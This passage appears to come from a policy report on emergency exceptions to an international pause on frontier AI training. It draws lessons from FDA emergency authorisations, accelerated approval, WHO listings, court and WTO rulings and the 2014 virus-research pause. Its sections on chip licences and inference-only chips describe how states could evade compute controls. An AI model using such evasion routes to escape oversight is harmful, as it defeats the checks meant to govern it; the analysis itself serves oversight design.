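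Joint custody therefore has to start with the first checkpoint. Inspectors who arrive after the run have to search the whole country for a disk holding a copy of the model, but inspectors present throughout can at least report that nobody carried one out. The state's researchers would also remember which methods worked, though they would have learned less that was new if training used only techniques from the approved list, as the draft requires.

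Some reviews will end without a decision. Under the WTO's rule, the permission would then end on a fixed day. The best default for the weights may be to lock them rather than release or delete them, because the council can release a locked model later but cannot restore a deleted one. The state could not use the model in the meantime, so it would have a reason to cooperate with the reviewers, but a hostile government on the council could keep the model locked by refusing to vote. A deadline and a majority vote would help, though the United States and China might insist on a veto.

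### Licences that stop the chips

The stages would be easier to enforce if the chips stopped on their own. Al Ramiah and colleagues list FLOP limits built into the hardware and offline licensing among the technical tools for a pause. With offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence signed by an authority, and it stops or slows down when the licence expires. The chip can check the signature without an internet connection.

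The licence for an emergency run should count operations. A licence that expires on a date, like a permission with an expiry date, could allow too much computation. In three days, 100,000 H100s at half speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the whole request. The first release after the Strict Threshold is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^20 for each of 3,900 chips. The council would issue licences for that amount, and the chips would stop at the limit even if the inspectors had left. To continue, a state would have to defeat the licence on every chip, which should take longer than ignoring a written instruction to stop.

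A licence would limit only how much a chip computes, so a state could train a different model from the one it described. Inspectors would still have to check the code and perhaps rerun parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. Operators could also save up the allowances of chips meant for inference and use them for training. The technical body could prevent some of this by tying each licence to one facility.

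None of this is ready to use. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms requiring changes to hardware are among the least ready for deployment. Scher and colleagues note that the owner of a chip in an unknown location could decline to update its firmware, the built-in software through which a licence would work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing and four require an authority's approval before training. An emergency permission released in stages would need both, and only the proposal by Harack and colleagues includes them.

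Until such licences exist, the simplest control is the power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when all the chips are in one monitored facility, an operator can cut the power from a single point. Inspectors could ask for a switch they control. A government determined to finish its training run could expel the inspectors, but everyone would then know that it had broken its conditions.

### What inference-only chips would leave

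Under the ten-year pause that Fithian and his co-authors proposed in October 2026, factories would make inference-only chips that lack some of the operations training requires, so the pause would not depend on switches or licences. Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also set up these chips to run only approved models.

Under this proposal, a council could eventually grant an emergency permission that nobody had the hardware to use. In the early years, it could assign some of the older training-capable chips to an urgent run. Those chips would also be the easiest means of cheating in that period, and Fithian said that the tools for verifying their use are still in development. As operators retired the chips, the emergency capacity would disappear. Scher and colleagues estimate that, if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country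 might need a decade or more to rebuild. They present this as an advantage because it leaves plenty of time to stop a cheat, but the delay would be a disadvantage for a government facing an epidemic.

*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the October authors, describes a possible exception. With enough cooperation, states could set up "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The article does not mention emergencies, but a preserve would suit an urgent training run well because inspectors would already know the site, the chips would already be there, and international staff could hold the weights from the start.

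Members could choose the size of a preserve by deciding how long a dangerous run there should take. If they wanted 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year, they could keep about 6,400 H100s running at half speed. The hypothetical run would then take about 18 days plus the time for tests. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take five years, long enough for the other members to notice and cut the power. If two states had emergencies in the same month, one would have to wait or they would have to share the chips.

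Inference-only chips would also make refusal more effective. If most of the world's chips ran only approved models, a government that secretly kept a refused model would need old training-capable chips to run it, and searching for those would already be part of the pause. A few hidden machines might be enough to use the model, but not to offer it to millions of people.

The same feature would delay the use of an approved model outside the preserve, because the authority would first have to add it to the approved list. Some of the proposed chips go further and build one model's architecture and weights into the circuits. If a flaw appeared in that model, retraining it in the preserve would produce better weights but would not repair the chips already installed. Hospitals that relied on them would have to wait for replacements or switch to chips that can load a corrected version, so it would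 be sensible for them to keep some chips of that kind in reserve.

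## Emergency authorisation of medicines and what it shows

Drug regulators have often let people use a product before the evidence was complete, and later trials have shown whether many of those decisions were right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has two procedures for this. An emergency use authorisation allows the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency. An accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease while it is still testing whether the drug helps patients.

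### A declaration first, then a decision on each product

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, 2021) governs emergency authorisation. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify it, based on one of four findings. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that there is a domestic emergency, the Secretary of Defense a military one, and the health secretary a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans living abroad. The fourth is a formal government finding that an agent is a material threat. In general the threat must be biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear, but the military ground also covers other imminent and deadly risks to troops.

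A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough to justify emergency authorisation. On 15 July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that there was either a military emergency or a significant potential for one, according to *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The FDA's web page *Emergency Use Authorization* lists current declarations, including one from August 2025 that allows the agency to authorise drugs for animals infested with the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh.

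By itself, a declaration permits no product. The FDA examines each one and may authorise it only if it concludes that:

- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

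For full approval, the manufacturer must normally provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works, and the FDA's review alone usually takes six to ten months. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) contrasts this strict standard with the emergency one. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) confirms that the emergency standard, "may be effective", requires less evidence, which can include animal studies and laboratory results. Under the same guidance, an approved alternative counts as unavailable if supplies cannot meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, the microbe may be resistant to it.

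Both steps can be quick. The health department declared on 4 August 2014 that the threat of Ebola justified the emergency use of tests, and the FDA authorised a Defense Department test the next day. In 2013 the gap was three days for H7N9 bird flu and seven for MERS, a coronavirus disease. The FDA encourages developers to send in data before an emergency, and it can authorise a product in advance if the health secretary has declared a potential emergency.

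When the FDA authorises an unapproved product for emergency use, it must attach certain conditions as far as circumstances allow. Doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency status, what its risks are and how much about them is unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. Other conditions cover record-keeping and reports of side effects. The FDA may also restrict who distributes the product or require more data on how well it works.

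The authorisation has no fixed term. It lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation, though patients who have begun treatment may continue if their doctor finds it necessary. The government must review each authorisation periodically and promptly publish its reasons for granting or revoking one. After a year, it must tell the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval. Section 564 leaves all these decisions to the agencies' discretion, which would make them hard to challenge in court.

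### Hydroxychloroquine

The declaration for COVID-19 drugs took effect on 27 March 2020. The next day the FDA authorised chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. BARDA, a government agency that funds medical defences, had applied for the authorisation. BARDA, the FDA and the secretary who had made the declaration all belonged to the same department. President Trump had promoted the drugs (Perrone, 2020, *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus*). Rick Bright, then BARDA's director, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed him to make the drugs widely available.

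The evidence was weak. According to a memorandum that the FDA (2020) published later, the drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients claimed that those on chloroquine improved more than an unspecified comparison group. French researchers had reported that virus levels in 20 treated patients fell further over six days than in an untreated group, but they had not assigned patients to the groups at random.

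The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, eleven weeks after granting it. By then two trials had provided better evidence. In a randomised trial of 150 hospital patients, 53 of the 75 who took hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus, against 56 of the 75 who did not. In RECOVERY, a much larger British trial, results announced on 5 June showed that 25.7 percent of about 1,500 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of about 3,100 on usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results showed no sign of a benefit. Doctors were also still reporting serious heart problems in patients taking the drug.

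New trials were only part of the reason. FDA pharmacologists re-examined the laboratory studies behind the authorisation and concluded that they had been misread. The studies measured the concentration of drug needed in the fluid around the cells. Readers had compared this with the amount that builds up in lung tissue, when they should have compared it with the much smaller amount circulating freely in the body. On the correct comparison, the authorised doses would probably have no effect on the virus, and a dose large enough to work would be toxic. The original papers were available in March, so a few more weeks of review might have prevented the mistake.

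Revoking the authorisation was easy. The government stopped supplying the drugs for COVID-19 from its stockpile, and patients already taking them could finish their treatment. Hydroxychloroquine stayed on sale as an approved drug for malaria and lupus, so doctors could still prescribe it.

### Tests that needed only a notice

On 16 March 2020, twelve days before it authorised hydroxychloroquine, the FDA announced a looser policy for COVID-19 antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection. Companies could sell the tests if they had validated them themselves and notified the agency, which would not review the results first. This was close to the notice-only allowances found in some treaties.

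The FDA had reasons to hurry. American public health laboratories had not been allowed to diagnose patients until 29 February, and many people who had been ill wanted to know whether they had had the virus. But *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) describes a market that quickly filled with bad products. MD+DI reported that the number of tests on sale rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April. Some of the tests came from firms that had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests whose true specificity was close to 20 percent. They had been advertised as 97 percent specific, meaning that 97 of every 100 uninfected people would correctly test negative.

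The FDA listed these tests on its website, and West and colleagues argue that the listing made unchecked products look officially approved. An international body that published a list of notified training runs would have the same problem.

On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. Shah and Shuren, in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, presented the change as part of a continuing effort to balance risks and benefits. Companies had to submit their data within ten days and meet minimum standards. A test had to detect at least 90 percent of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95 percent of people who had not been infected, measured on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples.

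Even a test that met these standards could give misleading results. If 5 percent of a population has been infected, 50 of every 1,000 people tested have had the virus, and the test finds 45 of them. It also wrongly reports about 48 of the other 950 as positive, so slightly more than half of all positive results are false. Scores were uncertain too, because the samples used to assess the tests were small. A test that found 27 of 30 infections would score 90 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 98 percent. The National Cancer Institute therefore began checking tests independently, and in June the FDA withdrew one test's emergency authorisation.

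By spring 2021 the FDA had barred 240 notified tests from distribution, but it did not recall those that companies had already sold. In February 2021 two of its officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March 2020 policy had been "flawed". MedTech Dive reported that they wanted the FDA to authorise products before sale in future emergencies and to have a faster way of evaluating them.

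### The first vaccines

The vaccine authorisations had much stronger evidence behind them. In October 2020 the FDA told developers that it expected at least half of a trial's participants to have been followed for two months or more after their last dose. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. There were 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95 percent. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people the counts were 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94 percent.

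Pfizer applied on 20 November. On 10 December a panel of outside experts debated the data in public and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. Pfizer received its authorisation the next day, three weeks after applying, and Moderna's followed a week later.

Trials of this size can measure a large benefit precisely, but they can miss rare harms. If *n* people receive a vaccine and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. With about 21,700 people in Pfizer's vaccine group, that is roughly one in 7,000. For example, the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine in February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people. In April, when Americans had received some 6.8 million doses, the health agencies knew of six cases of a rare and dangerous blood clot. The agencies immediately recommended a pause,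 which they lifted ten days later with a warning. No practical trial could have reliably detected a harm that affected about one person in a million.

Authorisation also made later evidence harder to collect. Once the FDA had authorised the vaccines, the companies offered them to volunteers who had received the placebo. This was fair to the volunteers, but it ended the best comparison for studying long-term effects. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, eight months after authorising it, using data from longer follow-up, and ordered further studies of heart inflammation.

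### What was left by 2026

The FDA revoked the emergency authorisations of the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025. *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) gives as the main reasons that approved vaccines were now available for people aged 65 or over and younger people at high risk, and that widespread immunity had reduced severe illness. The FDA did not base the decision on safety. The approvals did not cover healthy younger people, some of whom the emergency authorisations had covered.

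On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the remaining COVID-19 declarations were no longer justified. Respiratory Therapy reported that he gave 180 days' notice for devices and twelve months' notice for drugs, to allow an orderly transition. The three device declarations, which also cover tests and masks, end on 26 December 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The drug declaration ends on 29 June 2027, more than seven years after it began.

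FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* still listed six COVID-19 drugs in September 2026, including the antiviral molnupiravir, which has had emergency status since December 2021. Paxlovid, another antiviral, has had full approval for high-risk adults since May 2023 but only emergency status for children aged 12 and over. When the declaration ends, manufacturers must stop supplying the drugs for any of these uses that have not been approved.

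### The international version

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar procedure, the Emergency Use Listing, for vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. It developed the procedure after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and mostly uses it when its Director-General has declared an international health emergency. The product must be for a serious disease that could cause an epidemic and that existing products cannot deal with. Its manufacturer must show acceptable manufacturing quality and promise to finish its trials and apply for prequalification, the WHO's ordinary endorsement. The WHO normally reassesses a listing within a year.

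A WHO listing allows UN agencies to buy a product and gives countries without a strong regulator an assessment to rely on when they decide for themselves, but it does not legalise the product anywhere. The WHO listed its first vaccine, a new oral polio vaccine, in November 2020. On 31 December it listed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, twenty days after the United States authorised it.

The WHO can be stricter than a national regulator. India authorised Covaxin, a vaccine developed there, in January 2021, before its large trial had produced efficacy results. The WHO waited for those results and listed the vaccine in November. After a factory inspection the following March found manufacturing deficiencies, it suspended supply through UN agencies, although it saw no change in the balance of risks and benefits. The WHO could not withdraw India's own authorisation. In an AI pause, by contrast, the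 international body would itself have to grant or refuse permission, because a training run in one country could endanger the others.

### Drugs approved before the proof

Accelerated approval dates from 1992, when American patients with AIDS were demanding faster access to treatments. It lets the FDA approve a drug before the company has shown that the drug helps patients live longer or better. The company must show an effect on something quicker to measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, and must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

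In September 2022 the health department's Inspector General published a review of confirmatory trials. The FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 applications since 1992, and 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date, the longest by nearly twelve years. Between 2018 and 2021 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. Some delays had good causes. Patients may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo when any doctor can prescribe the drug.

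A 2024 study in *JAMA* by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. For 20 of the 46 approvals (43 percent), all with more than five years of follow-up, the drug had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug slowed tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still waiting. Some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit may still have helped, since a trial can fail to detect a real benefit, but most patients who took a drug under this procedure did not know whether it would help them live longer, and many never found out.

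Congress strengthened the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval, and it must specify the conditions of that trial by the date of approval. Companies have to report progress every six months, and the agency can use a shorter process to withdraw a drug. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because enrolment in its confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough.

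Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was the first drug withdrawn under the new procedure. The FDA approved it in February 2021, a confirmatory trial that year suggested that patients on it might die sooner, and the FDA made the withdrawal final in February 2024. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for about four years after its trial failed, until April 2023. Two cases are too few to measure how much the law helped, especially since Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States well before the final order.

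The European Union grants a similar conditional authorisation, which it used for the COVID-19 vaccines. It lasts one year, and to renew it the company must apply and report on the studies it has promised. An American accelerated approval, by contrast, continues until the FDA acts.

| Route | Evidence needed at the start | How long it lasts | What the maker owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency use authorisation | Product may be effective, benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | Records, reports of side effects, sometimes more data |
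| WHO Emergency Use Listing | Enough data on quality, safety and performance for an emergency | Normally reassessed within a year | Finished trials and an application for prequalification |
| US accelerated approval | Effect on a measure likely to predict benefit | Until the FDA withdraws or converts it | A confirmatory trial |
| EU conditional authorisation | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete data | One year, renewable | Studies listed in the authorisation |

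### What a training pause could copy

The most useful feature of Section 564 is that it separates declaring an emergency from authorising each product. Under an AI pause, a council of states could declare that a cyberattack or an epidemic justified emergency training, and technical experts could then judge each proposed run. One declaration would cover every applicant facing the same threat, and the experts would not have to decide whether a government was telling the truth about an attack. They could assess draft files in advance, as the FDA does, so that the remaining decision would take days.

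The body that declares an emergency would have to be more independent of the body that grants approval than was the case in Washington in March 2020, when a single department declared the emergency, applied for the drug's authorisation and approved it. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar weakness. The Council, which would presumably declare the emergency, also appoints the head of the technical body, and both of the Council's first members are likely applicants. A member that applies could at least lose its vote on the declaration.

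"May be effective" would be too weak a test for a training run. Hydroxychloroquine passed it on the basis of two small, poorly controlled studies and some laboratory results, and almost any larger model would pass it too, because it might help against a computer attack. In the hypothetical case of the state under attack, the experts could first ask for a pilot of up to 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval and takes under six hours on 1,000 H100-equivalents at half speed. If the small model found none of the weaknesses the attackers were using, the case for a large one would depend entirely on abilities expected to appear with scale. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the full run would be 500 times larger.

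The requirement that no alternative exist would be stricter and easier to apply. By analogy with the FDA's guidance, an existing model would be inadequate if the attackers had learned to get round it, and unavailable if its owner refused access. A state whose only reason was that it preferred to own its model would not meet the requirement. Testers could run gpt-oss-120b and similar public models on the applicant's problem within a day or two, although skilled engineers might get more out of a model than testers could in a hurried test.

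The FDA's published memorandum revoking its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine named the studies the agency had relied on, so outsiders could see how little evidence there had been and where the reasoning had failed. A technical body would have to keep some details of an attack secret, because describing the applicant's weakest systems would help the attacker. It could still publish the size of the run, its purpose, the conditions and the body's view of the alternatives, then release the rest once the applicant had repaired its networks.

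The history of accelerated approval suggests settling the follow-up before granting permission. A company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales, and a state that already has its model would have even less. The technical body could require the applicant, before the run began, to name the independent testers, give them computers and agree on a date for the full review. If the review was late, permission to use the model should lapse automatically, as an EU authorisation does if it is not renewed.

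### Where medicine is a poor guide

Regulators can stop the use of a medicine more easily than anyone could stop the use of an AI model. When the health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, clinics stopped giving it. People who had already received a dose still faced a risk, but it was limited and did not spread to others. The antibody tests were harder to control because the FDA let buyers keep those already sold. Copied model weights would be harder still to control, so an AI body's power to revoke approval would be a weak substitute for a careful initial decision.

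Medical regulators also have results before they decide. By December 2020 tens of thousands of people had taken each vaccine, and the FDA could count how many fell ill. Before a training run there is no model to test, so permission to train is closer to permission to start a clinical trial, which American law handles separately. A company sends its laboratory and animal data to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Early trials involve a few dozen people, and the company expands them only if the results are acceptable, much as a council could release computing in stages. A failed trial can injure its volunteers, but unlike a training run, it does not leave behind a product that a thief could copy and use.

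A pause would therefore need two emergency decisions, one on training the model and another on using it. Section 564 is a reasonable pattern for the second, because the model would then exist and testers could measure what it does. Tests could still miss rare harms. After a thousand tests without a dangerous result, a failure rate of about three in a thousand would remain possible, and at that rate a model that handles a million requests would fail about 3,000 times. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they would not resemble use by an attacker who is looking for failures.

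The last difference is who bears the risk. Under Section 564, patients must generally be told that they can refuse an unapproved product, and the FDA weighs benefits and risks that fall largely on the same people. A wrong antibody test could also endanger others, if someone who believed they were immune stopped taking precautions, but that was a secondary risk. Harm to others would be the main concern with a dangerous model. The applicant would get the defence the model provided, while people in other countries, who had no chance to refuse, would share the risk that someone stole the model and used it to attack them. Their governments could consent on their behalf only if they had a vote, which most would lack under Scher and colleagues' draft. At a minimum, the experts' assessment should weigh harm outside the applicant's borders as heavily as harm within them, and the council should let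 the states most exposed to the risk comment before it decides.

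## Testing whether a claim of urgency is true

Before a council weighs the risks of an emergency training run, it has to decide whether the emergency is genuine. An urgent request can fail on any of five claims: the harm is real, it will arrive before a full review could finish, the proposed run would reduce it, no safer option would work, and the applicant did not create the rush by waiting too long.

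The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, tested four of these claims in a 1997 judgment. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. In 1989 it stopped work, claiming an ecological emergency that included a threat to Budapest's drinking water. The Court found that Hungary had not sufficiently established the dangers and that they were not imminent. Hungary could also have treated the river water, which would have cost more but worked. The Court added that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. Hungary had agreed to speed up the work three months before stopping it.

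The judges had years to hear scientific evidence from both sides. A council deciding on a training run would have days, so the faster procedures of other institutions are a better guide to what the council could check.

### Whether the harm is real and near

A state that cannot wait for the ICJ's final judgment can ask for a temporary order. The Court grants one only if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the rights in dispute. Ukraine filed its case against Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began. On 16 March, 18 days after the filing, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia did not comply.

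The Court could move this quickly because it needed only a preliminary view of the law at this stage. It decided that it appeared to have jurisdiction and that the right Ukraine claimed was plausible. In February 2024, after fuller argument, it ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself breached the Genocide Convention. The Court's urgent finding of fact was sound, since everyone could see the war, but it later rejected part of the legal basis. An AI council could make a similar mistake if it correctly recognised an attack but then approved a training run that the agreement does not allow it to approve.

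The International Court of Justice treats a harm as urgent if it is likely to happen before the Court can decide the case. In 1991 Finland asked it to stop Denmark building a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the North Sea, because oil rigs from Finnish shipyards would be too tall to pass underneath. Under Denmark's schedule, the bridge would not obstruct the channel before the end of 1994. The Court expected to decide the case by then, so it refused to order a halt to construction.

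An applicant for training also needs time to run the computation and put the model to use, which the council should subtract:

time left for review = time until the harm − length of the run − time to test and deploy the model

If the harm is ten months away, the training run takes twelve days, and testing and deployment take two months, reviewers have about seven and a half months. That is too short for a twelve-month cycle but long enough for a careful examination. The applicant needs an earlier place in the ordinary queue, and the council could refuse a six-day decision without denying that the danger is real.

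Experts can disagree over the same facts, as they have at the World Health Organization. Its Director-General decides whether to declare an international health emergency after hearing non-binding advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. On 23 January 2020 the committee was split over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited. A week later, with more evidence of spread outside China, the committee agreed and he declared the emergency. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency for mpox and six supported it, and he declared one anyway.

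The recommendations that accompany a WHO declaration lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the committee meets again to consider whether the emergency continues. With these reviews, the COVID-19 emergency lasted until May 2023. Periodic review suits a declaration that many applicants will rely on, but for a single training run the council would have to check the facts again before each release of computing power.

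### Who may decide that there is an emergency

Governments often argue that only they can judge their own security. Russia did so at the World Trade Organization after it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. The trade rules allow a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that this wording left the whole question to the state.

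In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel ruled that whether there was an emergency was a question of fact, which it could decide for itself. The state could define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to at least plausibly protect them. Russia won on these terms. The panel did not need secret evidence, because the UN General Assembly had already described the situation as an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions over it.

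Another WTO panel used a similar approach in December 2022 to reject the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. It found that the problems the United States cited, mainly excess steelmaking capacity worldwide, did not amount to an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members, so the ruling had no legal effect. Even when an outside body tests a claim of emergency, a powerful state can refuse to accept the result.

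For health, the WTO's members chose the opposite rule. The Doha Declaration of 2001 lets each member determine what counts as a national emergency. In an emergency, a government that wants to license a patented medicine to another manufacturer can skip the usual negotiation with the patent holder. The patent holder still has a right to adequate payment, so a false or exaggerated claim mainly costs a company some money, at least part of which the government can repay.

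An AI pause could not safely copy Doha, because a false claim would expose every other country to a model that nobody had properly reviewed, and no payment would undo that exposure. The other members should accept nothing weaker than the 2019 panel's approach. The applicant could decide which of its interests matter most, but the technical body would decide whether the attack it cited was happening and whether the proposed run was plausibly connected to that attack.

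### Emergencies that the applicant created

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally gives the public notice and a chance to comment before it changes a reactor's licence. In an emergency, such as when a reactor would have to shut down without the change, a federal regulation (10 CFR 50.91(a)(5)) lets the Commission skip both steps if the change involves no significant safety hazard. The operator must explain why the emergency arose and why it could not have avoided it. If the Commission finds that the operator created the emergency by failing to apply in time, it will not skip the notice and comment.

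An operator that applies late can still get the amendment, but not through the faster procedure. While it waits, it may have to shut down the reactor and buy electricity elsewhere, so the cost falls mostly on the company that caused the delay. An AI council would often be in a harder position. If a health ministry knew about an epidemic for four months before applying, making it wait longer would harm patients because of the ministry's mistake.

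The council would do better to judge the delay separately from the danger. An emergency that the applicant caused can be as deadly as any other, so lateness is weak evidence about whether the run would help, though it is some evidence of how the applicant will behave next time. The council could approve a late request with tighter conditions, such as a smaller run and no use of the model outside the monitored site, and deny the government a second emergency request for some years.

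Lateness is easy to check where there is a dated record. The technical body could require the applicant to state when it first knew of the threat, and compare that date with incident reports, software warnings and purchase orders for chips. A developer that released a widely used model without testing it, and now needs to retrain it urgently, would be a harder case, because it caused the emergency by carelessness but missed no deadline. The nuclear rule would not apply, since it covers only operators that applied late. The reasoning in the Hungarian judgment would, because the Court looked at everything Hungary had done or failed to do.

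### The American pause on virus experiments

The closest precedent in research is a pause on experiments that could make dangerous viruses worse. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House and the US health department stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" studies reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more easily spread among them through the air. In a November FAQ, the U.S. government (2014) explained that work under contract had stopped and that it was asking researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling and studies of isolated genes could continue.

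An exception was possible if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". A researcher applied through the programme officer, who managed the project's funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded all the projects thought to be affected. The *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that advises the government, describe how NIH handled requests. The programme officer sent the request to an internal committee, and it then went to the office of the director of the infectious disease institute and finally to the NIH Director. NIH consulted the health department and notified the White House.

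NIH therefore judged the urgency of research it had chosen to fund, and no outside body had to agree. The board worried less about this than about delay. Its members voted 20 to 1 for a statement warning that the pause could halt research critical to public health and asking for a quick way to grant exceptions.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and later settled on 21. NIH director Francis Collins later said that 10 of them eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that five concerned influenza and five MERS. Nearly half of the paused projects therefore received an exemption meant for urgent cases.

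The first exceptions came about two months into the pause. GBH's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) describes researchers who were altering the MERS virus to make mice sicker, because scientists can use sick mice to test vaccines and drugs. MERS had by then infected hundreds of people in the Middle East. At a public meeting, the researchers argued that their changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments, was persuaded and called for an end to the pause on coronavirus work. NIH approved the mouse experiments the day after the meeting.

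The case that these experiments were safe was stronger than the case that they were urgent. People were dying of MERS, and a coronavirus researcher told the board that there was no animal model for the disease. But an animal model is an early step towards a vaccine, and ten years later there was still no licensed MERS vaccine for people. Although the written test was urgency, a critic was won over by the argument that the experiments were low-risk. An AI council would be similarly tempted to call a run urgent because it seemed harmless, when a harmless run should qualify for ordinary approval or a standing exemption.

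The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had done some of the most disputed bird flu experiments, did not apply for an exception. Instead, he asked the government to define the experiments of concern more narrowly so that he could continue the rest. He wanted to learn how bird flu might mutate to spread between people, to help prepare for a pandemic that might never come. That purpose is serious but hard to present as urgent in any particular month.

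Other work also escaped the pause because of how the pause was defined. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decided that the agency's own projects were not covered. The agriculture department decided the same about its bird flu research, because it experimented on poultry and the pause concerned mammals. At the board's meeting, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, questioned whether the CDC had applied the right rules to its projects. Nobody had to prove that any of this work was urgent. Similarly, the easiest way to avoid an AI pause could be to argue that a training run falls outside its definition.

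When the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014, it expected a twelve-month process, but the pause lasted 38 months, until 19 December 2017. HHS, the US health department, reports that the pause covered two projects that had passed scientific review in 2013, and that funders moved the money to other work within the same awards. The department reviewed both projects again under the rules that replaced the pause, at least four years after their first approval. An official who estimated the harm of refusing an exception in 2014 would have assumed a wait about a third as long as the real one.

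The replacement rules also required scientists to show that no feasible and equally effective method would give the same information with less risk. Lipsitch objected that some questions "can uniquely be answered with dangerous experiments", so an applicant could pass by asking one of those. A government could pass a similar test for AI training by saying it needs a new model that finds flaws in its networks better than any existing one, since only a training run would meet that need. If it said only that it needed to find the flaws, experts could suggest other tools. The council should therefore ask what harm the applicant wants to reduce and ignore its description of the solution.

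### The second pause

Section 3(b) of the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defined to cover more agents than the three viruses covered by the 2014 pause. Agency heads must report "any exception" to the White House science office for review, so exceptions are possible. Unlike the earlier pause, the order does not specify when an agency may grant one, and it does not mention urgency.

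In practice, NIH, the main funder, closed this route. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, announced that the agency would not accept requests for exceptions. NIH therefore did not have to judge which work was urgent, but it refused urgent work along with everything else.

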